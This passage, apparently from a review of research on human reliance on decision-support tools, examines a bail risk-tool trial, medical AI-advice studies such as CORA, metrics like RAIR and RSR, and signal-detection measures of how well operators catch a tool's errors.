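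The method can assess any tool that makes a recommendation for each case, even one not used in the trial. The researchers gave the same facts to Llama 3, an open language model, which also recommended unnecessary cash bail far more often than the commissioners imposed it. Llama 3 is now several generations old, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

### More agreement without a clear gain in accuracy

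The advice influenced commissioners. Their decisions matched the tool's recommendation in 716 of 948 cases (75.5%) when they had the printout and in 659 of 943 (69.9%) when they did not. The difference of 5.6 percentage points has a standard error of 2.0, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Commissioners agreed with the tool more often when they had its printout. They released fewer people for whom it recommended cash bail (17.1% of all cases, down from 20.7%) and required cash from fewer people for whom it recommended a signature bond (7.4%, down from 9.4%). These changes largely offset each other, so about a quarter of people faced cash bail in both groups. The printout seems to have had more effect on which people faced cash bail than on how many did.

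In the published analysis, the advice made no statistically significant difference to their error rate, false negatives or false positives. The earlier version of the paper found the same for missed court dates and violent crime. Applying the subtraction to the counts in Imai's slides gives slightly more errors with advice for these two outcomes, by 0.8 points for missed court dates and 2.0 for violent crime.

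A small benefit is still possible. By a rough calculation from the counts for new crime, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the error rate runs from a fall of 9.0 points to a rise of 5.5 points, although Ben-Michael and colleagues describe their estimates as relatively precise. If agreement with the tool rose by 5.6 points and the tool was right in every case that changed, the error rate would fall by 5.6 points, which is within that interval. If the tool was right in only half of those cases, the error rate would not change.

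A court that tracked only how often its commissioners followed the tool would see the same 5.6-point rise in both situations, and also if the tool was wrong every time and the error rate rose by 5.6 points. Agreement shows that advice has influenced operators, but it cannot show that they have become more competent.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for when commissioners should see the advice. The best rule they found was to show it only when both risk scores were fairly high and the tool had flagged the case for violent crime. This would reduce the error rate by about one percentage point compared with never showing the advice.

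### How far the result reaches

The published analysis covers about 40% of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present it as an illustration of their method rather than the trial's final result. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) had already summarised the final result in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. They also found that the printout moved decisions modestly towards the tool's recommendations. Among people with a new-crime score of 5, for example, commissioners gave signature bonds to 45% with the printout and 58% without it. But 28% of people in the printout group committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

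This larger dataset makes it less likely that the interim data missed a big effect on crime. It does not establish whether decisions became more accurate, because the summary compares people's behaviour rather than the number of correct decisions. If cash bail has little effect on behaviour, commissioners could become much better at choosing who should pay it without changing the crime rate.

Danser and colleagues suspect that cash bail has little effect. They estimate that about 95% of people would behave the same way under cash bail or a signature bond, and that the other 5% would offend or miss court only on a signature bond. They also suggest that the tool was poor at separating high-risk from low-risk people in Dane County. They regard both explanations as their best guesses.

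If they are right about the 5%, the definition of a correct decision becomes harder to defend. It counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would commit a new crime on a signature bond, even if cash bail would not prevent the crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Earlier work by some of the same researchers distinguished between people whom cash bail would stop from offending, people who would offend under either decision, and people who would not offend under either. That approach needs stronger assumptions because nobody can observe what one person would do under both decisions.

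Greiner and colleagues explain that Wisconsin law limits cash bail to the amount necessary to make sure the person returns to court. Other conditions, such as supervision, can be used to protect the public. In practice, commissioners focused mainly on whether the person would appear at the next hearing. The published paper scores their decisions by new crimes, so it judges them partly on an outcome that cash bail was not legally meant to prevent. The earlier version's results for missed court dates are a fairer test in this respect, and they also show no significant improvement.

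Judges may also have legitimate aims besides predicting behaviour, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the *omitted payoff problem*. A sentencing judge may jail someone at low risk of reoffending because the crime was serious, and an analysis that scores only predictions would count that as an error. The problem is smaller for bail, where the law gives judges a narrower purpose, but it would make the method harder to apply to sentencing.

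The trial also tested only one simple tool in one county. The tool adds up points. In its score for missed court dates, two recent failures to appear add 4 points and a pending charge adds 1, and a total of 5 points gives a score of 5 out of 6. Imai notes in slides that the tool "is not an AI". A better predictor might have given commissioners more useful advice. In simulations by Kleinberg and colleagues, a machine-learning model that made the release decisions itself could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%. Those figures don't measure what judges would do with such a model's advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the wider literature that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on judges' decisions, but they caution that the high-quality studies cover only a few tools, mostly in the United States.

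## Measures of reliance on advice

Commissioners in Dane County decided each case once, so researchers could compare how often the two groups agreed with the tool but could not see which commissioners had changed their minds. In a sequential design, researchers record the operator's first answer, the advice and the final answer for every case. They have built several measures of reliance from these records, and the choice of measure can make the same operators look gullible or fairly discerning.

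### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The *agreement fraction* is the share of all final decisions that match the advice. The *switch fraction* covers only cases where the operator's first answer differed from the advice, and is the share of those in which the operator changed to the tool's answer. For numerical estimates, researchers use the *weight of advice*, which is how far the operator moved towards the advice:

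weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a doctor puts a patient's risk of a stroke at 20%, the tool's estimate is 60%, and the doctor settles on 30%. The doctor has moved 10 of the 40 percentage points toward the tool's estimate, so the weight of advice is 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25. In a yes-or-no decision, a doctor who disagrees with the tool can only keep the original answer (a weight of 0) or switch (a weight of 1), so the average weight is the same as the switch fraction.

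None of these measures takes the correct decision into account. The doctor's weight of advice is 0.25 whether the patient's true risk is 20% or 60%. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a tool that is right in 7 of 10 yes-or-no cases and an operator who follows its advice in 7 of the 10. The operator gets all 10 decisions right by following the 7 correct recommendations and rejecting the 3 wrong ones, but only 4 right by following all 3 wrong recommendations and rejecting 3 correct ones. An operator who chose at random which 7 to follow would get 5.8 right on average, compared with 7 for one who accepted all 10.

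Accuracy alone does not measure how much an operator relied on the tool. With the same tool, an operator could be right 70% of the time while following anywhere from 40% to 100% of its advice.

How often people agree with a tool or switch to its answer can reveal little about how accurate they are. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) analyses the logic-puzzle answers of 249 online participants, whose tool gave correct advice on four of every six questions. After the first six, participants guessed how many they had got right. Those who guessed too low and those who guessed exactly right agreed with the tool about equally often (70% and 69%) and switched to its answer about equally often (50% and 53%), but the first group got 72% of the questions right and the second 61%. Part of this gap comes from the grouping, because people who happen to score well are more likely to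 have guessed too low.

### Eight combinations and three ways to label them

The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) supplies counts for these combinations from a test of CORA, a tool that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, answers a question with a language model and cites the passages it used. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. For each question they chose an answer, saw CORA's answer and citations, judged whether each cited passage supported that answer, and then kept or changed their own.

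Across the 736 decisions, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one did worse. The published totals are enough to calculate how many decisions fell into each combination. The last three columns of the table give the labels Raees and Papangelis found in their review of the field.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Decisions | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
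|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 44 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 61 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 110 | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 17 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
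| Right | Wrong | Right | 31 | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 6 | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | 467 | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

In the *traditional view*, only the advice and the final answer matter. A wrong final answer counts as over-reliance if the advice was wrong and under-reliance if the advice was right. Because this view needs no first answer, researchers can also use it in a concurrent design.

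The *appropriateness view* covers only the four combinations in which either the operator's initial answer or the tool's advice was right, but not both. In this view, "incorrect AI reliance" is over-reliance and "incorrect self-reliance" is under-reliance.

The *dominance view*, which Cabitza and colleagues introduced in 2023, covers all eight. In its labels, "beneficial" means that the final answer was right and "detrimental" that it was wrong. The rest of the label describes how the operator treated the advice. The labels can be confusing because a physician who drops a wrong answer for the tool's right one shows "beneficial over-reliance", although under the other two views, this is what an operator should do.

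These labels all assume only two possible answers. In a multiple-choice test, the physician and the tool can give different wrong answers, so some of the 44 decisions in the top row may come from physicians who kept their own wrong answer rather than relying on CORA.

### RAIR and RSR

The appropriateness view comes from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, who developed an idea from the earlier paper *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (2022). They measure reliance with two numbers, one for each kind of advice:

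*Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) = cases where the operator was first wrong, the tool was right and the final answer was right ÷ all cases where the operator was first wrong and the tool was right

*Relative self-reliance* (RSR) = cases where the operator was first right, the tool was wrong and the final answer was right ÷ all cases where the operator was first right and the tool was wrong

An operator who always accepted correct advice and rejected incorrect advice would score 100% on both RAIR and RSR. Someone who accepted all advice would have a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and someone who never changed an answer would have a RAIR of 0% and an RSR of 100%.

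Schemmer and colleagues give two reasons for leaving out cases where the operator's first answer matched the tool's advice. If the operator keeps that answer, nobody can tell whether they relied on the tool or on their own judgement. If the operator changes it, it is doubtful whether they relied on either. They also argue that it matters ethically whether a tool's advice led someone to make a mistake or the person would have made it anyway, a distinction the traditional view does not make.

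In the CORA study, RAIR was 110 ÷ (110 + 61) = 64.3%, and RSR was 31 ÷ (31 + 17) = 64.6%.

Although the two rates are nearly equal, the physicians gained far more from the advice than they lost. They corrected 110 answers after good advice and spoiled 17 after bad advice, because CORA was right in 171 of these disagreements and wrong in only 48. If CORA had been right in 48 and wrong in 171, the same RAIR and RSR would have meant about 31 corrections and 61 spoiled answers, and the physicians would have done worse with the tool than without it. RAIR and RSR describe how operators respond to advice, so researchers also need to report accuracy to show whether the advice helped.

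### Over-reliance of 66% or 35%

CORA was wrong in 44 + 0 + 17 + 31 = 92 decisions. The physician's final answer was wrong in 44 + 17 = 61 of them. On the traditional count, then, over-reliance was 61 ÷ 92 = 66%. In the appropriateness view it is one minus RSR, which is 17 ÷ 48 = 35%. The figures for under-reliance differ just as much:

| | Traditional count | Appropriateness view |
|---|---|---|
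| Over-reliance | 61 of 92 (66%) | 17 of 48 (35%) |
| Under-reliance | 67 of 644 (10%) | 61 of 171 (36%) |

By the traditional count, the physicians seem to have relied on CORA too readily. They ended up wrong in two-thirds of the cases where CORA was wrong, and in only a tenth of those where it was right. In the appropriateness view, over-reliance and under-reliance were about equally common. The results differ because the appropriateness view leaves out cases in which the physician and CORA were both wrong throughout or both right throughout. The 44 decisions of the first kind raise the traditional figure for over-reliance, and the 467 of the second kind lower the figure for under-reliance.

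A hospital can use the 66% to estimate how often a wrong answer from the tool will end in a wrong decision. The 35% measures how often the tool leads physicians to abandon a right answer. In the other 44 cases, the physicians had answered wrongly before they saw CORA's answer, so the tool cannot have caused those mistakes, but it did not help to correct them.

Physicians gave the right final answer despite wrong advice from CORA in 31 cases, and in all of them their first answer had also been right. When CORA was wrong and their first answer was too, which happened in 44 cases, they never corrected it. In this study, then, catching the tool's mistakes depended on the physicians' unaided skill. That skill was lower in the cases where CORA was wrong, with 52% of first answers right, compared with 73% where CORA was right.

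Chanda and colleagues had no comparison group that reconsidered its answers without a tool, so some of the improvement might have come from thinking twice. If reconsidering alone had helped much, a few of the answers in the same 44 cases should have improved. This evidence is only suggestive, because these questions were harder and CORA's wrong answer may have led physicians away from the right one.

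Schoeffer and colleagues use "over-reliance" in yet another sense, to mean following a tool more often than it is right. By that definition, the same physicians slightly under-relied on CORA, because at most 638 of their 736 final answers (86.7%) matched CORA's, and CORA was right 87.5% of the time. A reported rate of over-reliance therefore means little unless the reader knows which cases the researchers counted.

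### Readiness to switch

A high RSR may mean that operators recognise bad advice, or only that they rarely change their minds. To tell these apart, it helps to compare RAIR, the rate at which operators gave up a wrong answer for good advice, with one minus RSR, the rate at which they gave up a right answer after bad advice.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 online participants, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers picked the reviews so that the tool was right on exactly half of them. Some participants saw only the tool's answer. Others also saw an explanation that highlighted the words that had most influenced the tool.

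| Group | Switched after right advice (RAIR) | Switched after wrong advice (1 − RSR) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews, no explanation | 29.6% | 28.1% | 1.5 points |
| Hotel reviews, with explanation | 38.9% | 30.6% | 8.3 points |
| CORA study, all decisions | 64.3% | 35.4% | 28.9 points |

Participants without explanations switched almost as often to wrong advice as to right advice, so their high RSR (71.9%) was probably due to a general reluctance to switch. Schemmer and colleagues instead took it as a sign that people were good at recognising wrong advice. The physicians in the CORA study were much better at telling right advice from wrong. Comparing the two switching rates is only a rough test, because RAIR and RSR come from different cases, which may not be equally hard. Detection ability (d′) gives a more formal way to separate readiness to object from skill at spotting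 errors.

In the hotel-review task, explanations raised participants' RAIR by 9.3 points (p = 0.05), while the small fall in RSR could easily be due to chance. Accuracy rose by 2.5 points after participants saw advice with explanations, but fell by 1.6 points in the group without them. Explanations seem to have helped here, though both groups' accuracy stayed below 57% on a task where guessing gives 50%.

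Other explanations have improved one measure but worsened the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants who saw explanations with examples had a higher RAIR than those whose explanations showed only which features had mattered. But they had a lower RSR than participants who saw no explanation, which a study reporting only RAIR would have missed. The estimates are very imprecise (the fall in RSR could be anywhere from 1.0% to 24.6%), but the pattern is what one would expect if examples made people more willing to accept any advice.

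A combined score can mislead in a similar way. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested written explanations in two comparisons and found that they increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points. But participants overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. There was also no sign that explanations had a different effect on people's willingness to follow right advice than on their willingness to follow wrong advice. Appropriate reliance may have increased only because people followed the tool more often.

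Case difficulty also makes people harder to compare. RAIR is based only on the questions a person first got wrong. For an expert, these are likely to be hard, while for a novice they include many easy ones. Two operators can therefore differ in RAIR even if they are equally good at judging advice.

Individual scores are also unstable when wrong advice is rare. Each participant in *Knowing About Knowing* received only two wrong recommendations per set of six questions, so a person's RSR for one set could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and it was undefined if they initially answered both of those questions wrong. Among people who had underestimated their scores and then took a short tutorial, average RSR fell from 72% in the first set to 30% in the second. The tutorial may have harmed them, but some of the fall is expected when people are chosen partly for a high score and then tested again.

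### When a citation seems to support the answer

In the CORA study, how physicians responded to the advice was strongly associated with whether they thought the citations supported it. When CORA was right and the physician had first been wrong, physicians switched to the right answer in 93 of 121 cases (76.9%) if they judged that at least one citation supported CORA's answer, and in 17 of 50 cases (34%) if they judged that none did. When CORA was wrong and the physician had first been right, physicians kept the right answer in 8 of 23 cases (34.8%) if at least one citation seemed to them to support CORA's answer, and in 23 of 25 cases (92%) if none did.

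Physicians who saw no support changed their answer after 34% of right advice and 8% of wrong advice. Those who saw support changed it after 77% of right advice and 65% of wrong advice. Apparent support was therefore associated with much more switching and a smaller gap between right and wrong advice.

A supportive citation was still a useful sign that CORA was right. On 192 questions that three physicians had rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found a supportive citation and 65.8% of the time when they did not. Physicians therefore had some reason to give weight to the citations, even if doing so sometimes led them to a wrong answer. This is one form of the objection that following wrong advice can be reasonable.

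The figures for wrong advice are based on only 48 decisions. The 95% confidence interval for the 34.8% is 17% to 53%, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the gap between the two groups is too large to be due to chance alone. A more accurate tool would produce even fewer decisions with wrong advice, unless researchers recruited more physicians or deliberately included more wrong answers.

Chanda and colleagues also did not assign supportive citations at random. Physicians judged the citations after seeing CORA's answer, and those who already found it convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it. Some wrong answers may also have been more plausible than others and come with more relevant passages. To test whether the citations themselves persuaded people, researchers would have to show the same wrong answer to some physicians with a relevant-looking citation and to others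 without one. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment of this kind.

### A field without a standard measure

Raees and Papangelis chose their 22 experiments because each used some objective measure of appropriate reliance, so one might expect them to be fairly comparable. Ten took the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. The measures they reported varied even more:

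| Measure | Studies reporting it (of 22) |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| RAIR | 10 |
| RSR | 9 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
| Agreement fraction | 8 |
| Switch fraction | 8 |
| Accuracy where operator and tool first disagreed | 5 |

More studies reported over-reliance than under-reliance, but a low rate of over-reliance doesn't show that operators use a tool well, because they can reach zero by ignoring it altogether. At least one study reported relative AI reliance (RAIR) without relative self-reliance (RSR), so readers can't tell whether its participants could resist bad advice.

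The people and tools in these experiments also differ from those in hospitals and courts. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, and seven used a simulated tool whose answers the researchers had prepared. In nearly half of the studies, the task was unrelated to the participants' expertise. Novices who know little about a task give few right answers at first, so RSR may be based on lucky guesses. The CORA study is more informative because its participants were physicians, although they were answering examination-style questions rather than treating patients.

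Most of the 22 experiments also measured reliance only once. Operators who use a tool every day may learn where it fails or gradually stop checking it, and a single session would not show either change.

### Measures of influence

High agreement may only mean that operator and tool are both usually right. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, therefore use an *influence index*, which measures how agreement changes after operators see the tool's advice. They calculate agreement beyond chance, using a statistic similar to kappa, and subtract the figure for the operator's first answers from the figure for the final answers. An index above zero means that operators moved towards the tool after seeing its advice.

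The *automation bias* ratio compares the odds that an operator drops a right answer after wrong advice with the odds that the operator keeps it. The *self-anchoring* ratio compares the odds that an operator keeps a wrong answer despite right advice with the odds that the operator corrects it. In both ratios, a value above 1 means the mistake was more common than the right response.

Campagner and colleagues applied these measures to four earlier medical studies, all of which asked for a first answer before showing advice:

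| Task | Agreement with tool | Influence index | Automation bias ratio | Self-anchoring ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 81% | 0.13 | 0.21 | 1.90 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 79% | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Spine X-rays | 72% | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Knee MRI scans | 71% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 6.94 |

Agreement was almost the same for the X-rays and the MRI scans, but the advice had the most influence in the X-ray study and practically none in the MRI study. The 12 radiologists who read the MRI scans were right 79% of the time on their own, and the simulated tool was right 80% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, two readers with those accuracies would agree in about 67% of cases even if their mistakes were unrelated, so agreement of 71% is weak evidence that the radiologists used the advice. The self-anchoring ratio of 6.94 also suggests that the advice had little influence, and these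 radiologists usually kept their wrong answers when the tool was right. The X-ray result is less certain because it comes from seven orthopaedists who looked at 12 images each.

The influence index has the same limitation as the switch fraction, because it rises whether operators move towards right or wrong advice. The two ratios take correctness into account but add little to RAIR and RSR. For the CORA study, the automation bias ratio would be 0.54, almost the same as the 0.55 obtained by dividing the 17 spoiled answers by the 31 that physicians kept. Campagner and colleagues argue that their ratios can be more precise because the formula includes every case. That seems doubtful here, because the result still depends almost entirely on the same 48 decisions.

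RAIR and RSR leave out cases in which the operator already agrees with the advice. Advice can still make these operators more or less confident, and a doctor's confidence may determine whether they order another test. Campagner and colleagues therefore count reliance as appropriate if the operator becomes more confident when both operator and tool are right, or less confident when both are wrong. They then compare the total with what they would expect if the operator's and the tool's answers were unrelated and confidence was equally likely to rise or fall. The resulting score, *appropriate influence*, was 0.04 for the heart traces and negative for the other three tasks, with the lowest value (−0.59) for the MRI scans.

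The radiologists' accuracy improved slightly after they saw the advice, so a negative score does not necessarily mean that the advice did harm. They rated their confidence from 1 to 6, and a radiologist who was right and had already chosen 6 could not go higher and so got no credit. The formula also gives no credit when confidence stays the same, although the chance model does not allow for unchanged ratings. Experienced operators who are often right and confident could therefore score poorly for appropriate influence while making good decisions.

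## Measuring whether operators notice the tool's mistakes

An operator can resist bad advice just by being reluctant to change their mind, as the people judging hotel reviews seem to have been. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists have used since the 1950s, separates a general readiness to object from the ability to tell wrong advice from right. The signal to be detected here is wrong advice, so objecting to wrong advice is a *hit* and objecting to right advice is a *false alarm*. A radiologist who rejects a mistaken cancer alert scores a hit, even though the scan shows no cancer.

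The theory assumes that every output gives the operator some impression that something is wrong. Wrong outputs give a stronger impression on average, but the two kinds overlap, because some mistakes look plausible and some sound advice looks odd. The operator objects whenever the impression passes a threshold. *Detection ability* (d′, pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the average impressions from wrong and right outputs. The *criterion* (c) is the position of the threshold, measured from the midpoint between those averages. Researchers estimate both from the hit rate *H* and the false-alarm rate *F*:

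d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean. Half of the curve lies below the mean, so z(50%) = 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the mean, so z(84%) is about 1 and, by symmetry, z(16%) is about −1. An operator who objects to the same share of wrong and right advice has a d′ of 0. The value of c is positive if the operator needs strong evidence before objecting and negative if weak evidence is enough.

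Three invented operators show the difference:

| Operator | Wrong advice objected to (H) | Right advice objected to (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | 50% | 16% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Suspicious | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Sharp | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0.0 |

The suspicious and the sharp operator catch the same share of mistakes, so a test made up only of wrong advice would give them the same mark. But the suspicious operator also objects to half of all the good advice, and is no better than the reluctant one at telling good advice from bad. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), who are developing a commercial test of AI use at work, therefore recommend in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* placing true but surprising statements beside the errors and scoring the responses to both.

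If keeping one's own answer counts as an objection, the switching rates give a rough d′ of 0.04 for the people who judged hotel reviews without explanations and 0.74 for the physicians who used CORA.

### Experts checking planted errors

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured both rates with an AI that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts from universities in Taiwan, all with teaching experience, first watched 12 videos and gave their own scores. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each one from 1 to 5, and could change their own score. The researchers had secretly changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. After discarding the planted errors that experts could not fairly have checked from the video, they compared the remaining 26 with 80 unaltered scores that were right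 to within one point.

If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as an objection, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the right scores:

d′ = z(0.44) − z(0.10) = −0.15 + 1.28 = 1.13

c = −½(−0.15 − 1.28) = 0.72

So the experts had some ability to spot a wrong score, but they tended to accept the scores they were shown. They caught larger errors more often, objecting to 29% of planted scores that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. With the same false-alarm rate, d′ would be 0.7, 1.1 and 1.4.

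About a quarter of the scores in this comparison were wrong, so roughly 59% of the objections were justified. A tool in everyday use should be wrong less often. If it were wrong in 5% of cases, and the experts' rates of objecting to wrong and right outputs both stayed the same, then among 1,000 outputs they would object to 22 of the 50 wrong ones and 95 of the 950 right ones. Only 22 of their 117 objections, or 19%, would be justified. A radiologist's precision falls for the same reason when cancer is rare.

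The experts probably found errors easier to notice because they had already formed a view of each video and had been warned that the assistant could be wrong, though not that anyone had planted errors. One researcher, who had seen the AI's comments, decided which scores were right, but this seems to have had little effect on measured detection. The area under the ROC curve, calculated from the agreement ratings, was 0.77 with this researcher's answers and 0.77 or 0.78 with four alternative sets of answers based only on the experts' first scores.

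Doubting an output rarely led experts to change their own score. They revised it after 21% of planted errors and 17% of correct AI scores. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without acting on it. But an expert who has already given a sound score should keep it when the AI's score is wrong, so this finding is less worrying than it sounds. Missed errors also usually did no damage in this study, because the expert's first score stood. Operators who see the advice from the start lack this protection because they have no earlier answer to keep.

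The low revision rate suggests that an office could use recorded doubts by sending the doubted outputs to a second person, as in the example of caseworker C. If the tool errs in 5% of cases, about four in five of the referred outputs would be correct.

### How readily an operator should object

No criterion is best for every job. The right one depends on how often the tool errs and on what each kind of mistake costs. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, give the standard formula, which Peh and colleagues apply to the checking of AI output. Applied to advice, it is:

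β* = (share of outputs that are right ÷ share that are wrong) × (cost of a needless objection ÷ cost of a missed error)

Each cost is how much worse it is to respond wrongly than correctly. The operator should object when the evidence is at least β* times as likely if the output is wrong as if it is right. If the impressions from wrong and right outputs follow bell curves of equal width, the best criterion is c = ln β* ÷ d′, where ln is the natural logarithm.

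Suppose an operator has the experts' d′ of 1.13 and a missed error is ten times as bad as a needless objection. The table gives the best policy for 1,000 outputs from tools with different error rates.

| Tool's error rate | Best c | Errors caught | Errors missed | Needless objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −1.06 | 237 of 250 (95%) | 13 | 518 |
| 5% | 0.57 | 25 of 50 (50%) | 25 | 122 |
| 1% | 2.03 | 1 of 10 (7%) | 9 | 5 |

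A sensible operator objects less as the tool improves, because a suspicious-looking output is then more likely to be right. With the tool that errs in 1% of cases, this operator's best policy lets more than nine in ten errors through. A low catch rate therefore doesn't prove that an operator is lazy. Peh and colleagues define over-reliance as a criterion for objecting that is too lenient towards the tool, given what is at stake. This differs from the definitions based on switching.

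More errors also get past the operator when the tool errs in 5% of cases than when it errs in 25%. Total harm is still lower with the more accurate tool, because the operator makes about 400 fewer needless objections. But a hospital that counted only uncaught errors would think this tool did more harm.

Telling operators to be more vigilant changes c, so they catch more errors but also object to more sound advice. Raising d′ is more useful. With a d′ of 2 instead of 1.13, the best policy for the 1% tool would catch 44% of its errors and object to 1.6% of its sound advice. Operators might reach that d′ with better evidence about each case or more time to check. A hospital could also make objections less burdensome, for instance by providing a quick second opinion, which would justify objecting more often.

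### When the thing to be found is rare

Experiments on searching images for rare targets suggest that people shift their criterion in this way. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 breast radiologists over nine months. Only about 1% of the scans the radiologists read in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 inserted scans in one laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers.

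The false positive rate was also lower in the clinic, at 20% compared with 27%, although that difference could be due to chance. Evans and colleagues attribute the misses to a stricter criterion, which is consistent with the c values calculated from their rates (0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory). The same rates give a lower d′ in the clinic (1.4 compared with 1.8), so the radiologists may also have searched less well, but 50 cancers are too few to be sure.

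The two settings differed in more than the share of cancers, because the radiologists in the laboratory knew that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made the radiologists less careful. The researchers could not test high prevalence in the clinic because radiologists would have noticed at once that half their patients had cancer.

Untrained people in laboratory studies can also miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. But *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rarer lesions, even among novices, perhaps because its task was fairly easy.

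The shift can also go the other way. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* describes earlier experiments in which people became more willing to report a target when targets were rare. When people do not know the rate beforehand, the direction of the shift can depend on whether they learn after each case if they were right. Many operators get no such feedback, or get it years later, as with the rejected alerts in German breast screening. This makes it hard to predict from these experiments alone how operators will adjust.

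In all this research, people were looking for an object or a disease, not for wrong advice. Such targets make up well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and airport baggage checks, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026). A good tool's mistakes are also rare, so experts who catch 44% of errors when a quarter of the outputs are wrong may well catch fewer when only 1% are.

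One way to try to keep operators alert is to plant extra errors in their everyday work. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested the equivalent in simulated breast screening by adding fake targets. In its second experiment, participants found more targets, but their false alarms rose almost threefold, to about 20%, and their detection ability did not improve. Wolfe and colleagues had earlier tested seven remedies, and only a burst of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare targets. It too increased false alarms. Such measures seem mainly to lower the criterion, meaning that people report a target on weaker evidence. This does not make anyone better at telling wrong from right, but it may be worth doing where a miss would be very serious.

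### How the form of advice moves the criterion

The way a tool presents its help can also change how much evidence people require. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) showed 290 people in the UK sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some sets contained words that hinted at a theme that was not there. Each person did ten trials with feedback and then ten without. Any recommendations came from prepared GPT-4 outputs that were right 70% of the time.

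The signal here is a theme, not an error by the tool, so a lower c means that people needed less evidence to say "present". The researchers assigned participants at random to work without AI or with one of four kinds of help:

| Help | Change in c compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with a way to explore alternatives | −0.21 |
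| Evidence to explore, without a recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

Neither overall accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. A study that reported only accuracy would have found no effect of the design, although the mix of errors had changed. For someone with a d′ of 1, lowering c by 0.34 from 1.16 (the model's baseline without AI) would raise hits from 25% to 37% and false alarms from 5% to 9%. In police work, which inspired the task, this shift would lead officers to find more suspects but also to accuse more innocent people.

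Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias and favour designs without a recommendation, which keep people's standards of evidence stable. Their evidence is strongest against recommendations with explanations. The gap between a recommendation alone and no recommendation is only 0.10, which could be due to chance. Exploring the evidence also took longer, at 48.5 seconds per decision versus 28.9 for a plain recommendation.

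A shift in the criterion can be appropriate. Douer and Meyer show that a person using a reliable warning system should need less evidence of a problem after an alarm and more when no alarm sounds. A single c for each person averages over both situations, so it cannot show whether people were adjusting sensibly to each recommendation or just saying "present" more often. The people without AI were also very reluctant to say "present", and the recommendations moved the people with AI closer to the neutral point.

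Participants who knew more about this kind of puzzle had a higher d′ (sensitivity) but not a different c (response bias). Benk and Miller infer that experts are as susceptible to bias as novices. However, the participants were all members of the public, so the result is weak evidence about forensic analysts or doctors.

### Unfair outputs

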